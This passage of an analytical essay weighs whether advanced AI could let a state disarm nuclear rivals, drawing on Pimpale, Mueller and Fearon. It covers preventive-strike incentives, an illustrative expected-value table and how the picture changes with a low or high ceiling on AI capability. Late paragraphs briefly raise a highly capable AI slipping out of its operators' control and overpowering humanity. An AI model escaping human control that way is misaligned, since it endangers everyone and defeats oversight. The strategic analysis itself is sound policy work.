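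A rival that notices an attacker building a disarming force may decide to act first, and the work would be difficult to hide. Pimpale suggests that a state could disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as data centers, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty, but he admits that an interceptor network is hard to pass off as anything else. If a four-year program had a 20 percent chance of discovery each year, it would have a 41 percent chance of staying secret until the end.

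The attacker could instead build openly and hope its rival would give in without a war. Pimpale sees this as less bloody and less exposed to spies. But it would give the rival years of warning.

The rival's leaders would have to weigh the risks of attacking now against the danger of waiting. Let *b* be the probability they assign to the build-up leaving them defenseless, *s* the chance that an attack now would prevent this, *L* what they would lose by becoming defenseless, and *K* their expected loss from attacking, including the risk of nuclear war. An attack looks worthwhile if *b* × *s* × *L* is greater than *K*. The table uses invented values of *b* and *s*, with *L* at 100 and *K* at 20.

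| Year of the build-up | *b* | *s* | Expected benefit of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 16 |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 30 |
| 3 | 80% | 30% | 24 |
| 4 | 95% | 10% | About 10 |

In this example, the rival has reason to attack in years two and three. In the first year it is not worried enough, and by the fourth it is too late to attack. As Pimpale notes, destroying data centers or chip factories no longer helps once the weapons the AI designed are in place.

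*b* represents what leaders believe, which can be wrong. Mueller argues that expectations about AI affect stability more than its real capabilities do. An American government that never planned to disarm China could raise *b* just by building a large missile defense and talking about it too confidently.

Better intelligence would help, but AI progress is hard to observe. The Modern War Institute compares this with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, when American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials doubted the evidence at first. A new AI system leaves no such trace in the air, so a rival might have to judge the leader's progress from rumors, equipment purchases and the claims of companies trying to attract investors. Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do militarily, but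 he recognizes that those companies have strong reasons to exaggerate it.

A frightened government could respond without attacking. It could build more warheads, as the Soviet Union did in the 1980s when the United States was working on missile defenses it never completed. It could also rely more on launch on warning, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. Pimpale expects major powers to start making such changes before anyone finishes the new weapons. A disarming force that turned out not to work could therefore still cause a nuclear war.

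The historical record is somewhat reassuring. The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, and the Soviet Union did not attack it to stop it from building more. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, yet no war followed. Mueller also points out that leaders going to war are generally reluctant to take large risks knowingly. But these build-ups were slower than the one Pimpale imagines, and the Soviet Union had time to respond with forces of its own.

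An agreement could remove the reason to attack if the weaker state trusted the leader to keep it, but the leader might be tempted to break its promise once it was further ahead. Pimpale suggests that the leader could put up collateral, such as recent missile designs or the weights of an AI model, which the weaker state would receive if the leader broke the agreement. He still expects the weaker state to get poor terms, because the leader will bargain on the basis of the power it expects to have later. A government might find those terms so humiliating that it would rather risk attacking.

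### If the ceiling on intelligence is low

Nobody knows how far AI can surpass people at the tasks that matter for war. If it never gets far beyond the best human experts, except that it works faster, more cheaply and in huge numbers, rivals would have a good chance of catching up, because the leader would eventually run out of room to improve. Industry, alliances and geography would then matter about as much as software.

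In this world, an attacker might still reach the disabling margin for a while, because large numbers of expert hackers could badly damage data centers. Keeping every rival's AI program disabled would be much harder. An attacker probably still could not reach the disarming margin against the United States, Russia or China, though a rich one might reach it against a state with a few dozen warheads. Fearon's cheap countermeasures would have time to work.

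A low ceiling on AI intelligence would not rule out Pimpale's scenario, which relies more on cheap engineering than on genius. But the result would then depend on a long and visible industrial effort, giving rivals years to respond or attack. A low ceiling would also weaken the case for a pivotal act, because an AI no cleverer than the best people would be less likely to overpower humanity.

### If the ceiling is high

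If AI can go far beyond human ability, a lead of months could become an enormous gap in what the two sides can design. The lead needed to disable a state's AI program might also move closer to the lead needed to disarm its nuclear forces, because microscopic machines that could reach every GPU might reach warheads too. Cheap decoys would be little help against an attacker that could inspect every truck from the inside.

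Some obstacles would remain. The machines would need time to spread, and a submarine that stayed at sea would be harder to reach than a data center. The attacker still could not rehearse the operation, so its leaders would be risking their cities on the AI's own estimate of whether it would succeed. They would also have to trust that a system far more capable than they were was still under their control.

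Fearon objects to arguing from this case. He compares it to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, because someone can always answer a proposed defense by imagining a stronger AI. If AI could do anything that physics allows, he argues, racing to build it would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. States would have to attempt this before they had such an AI themselves, and some of the laboratories they attacked would be in countries with nuclear weapons.
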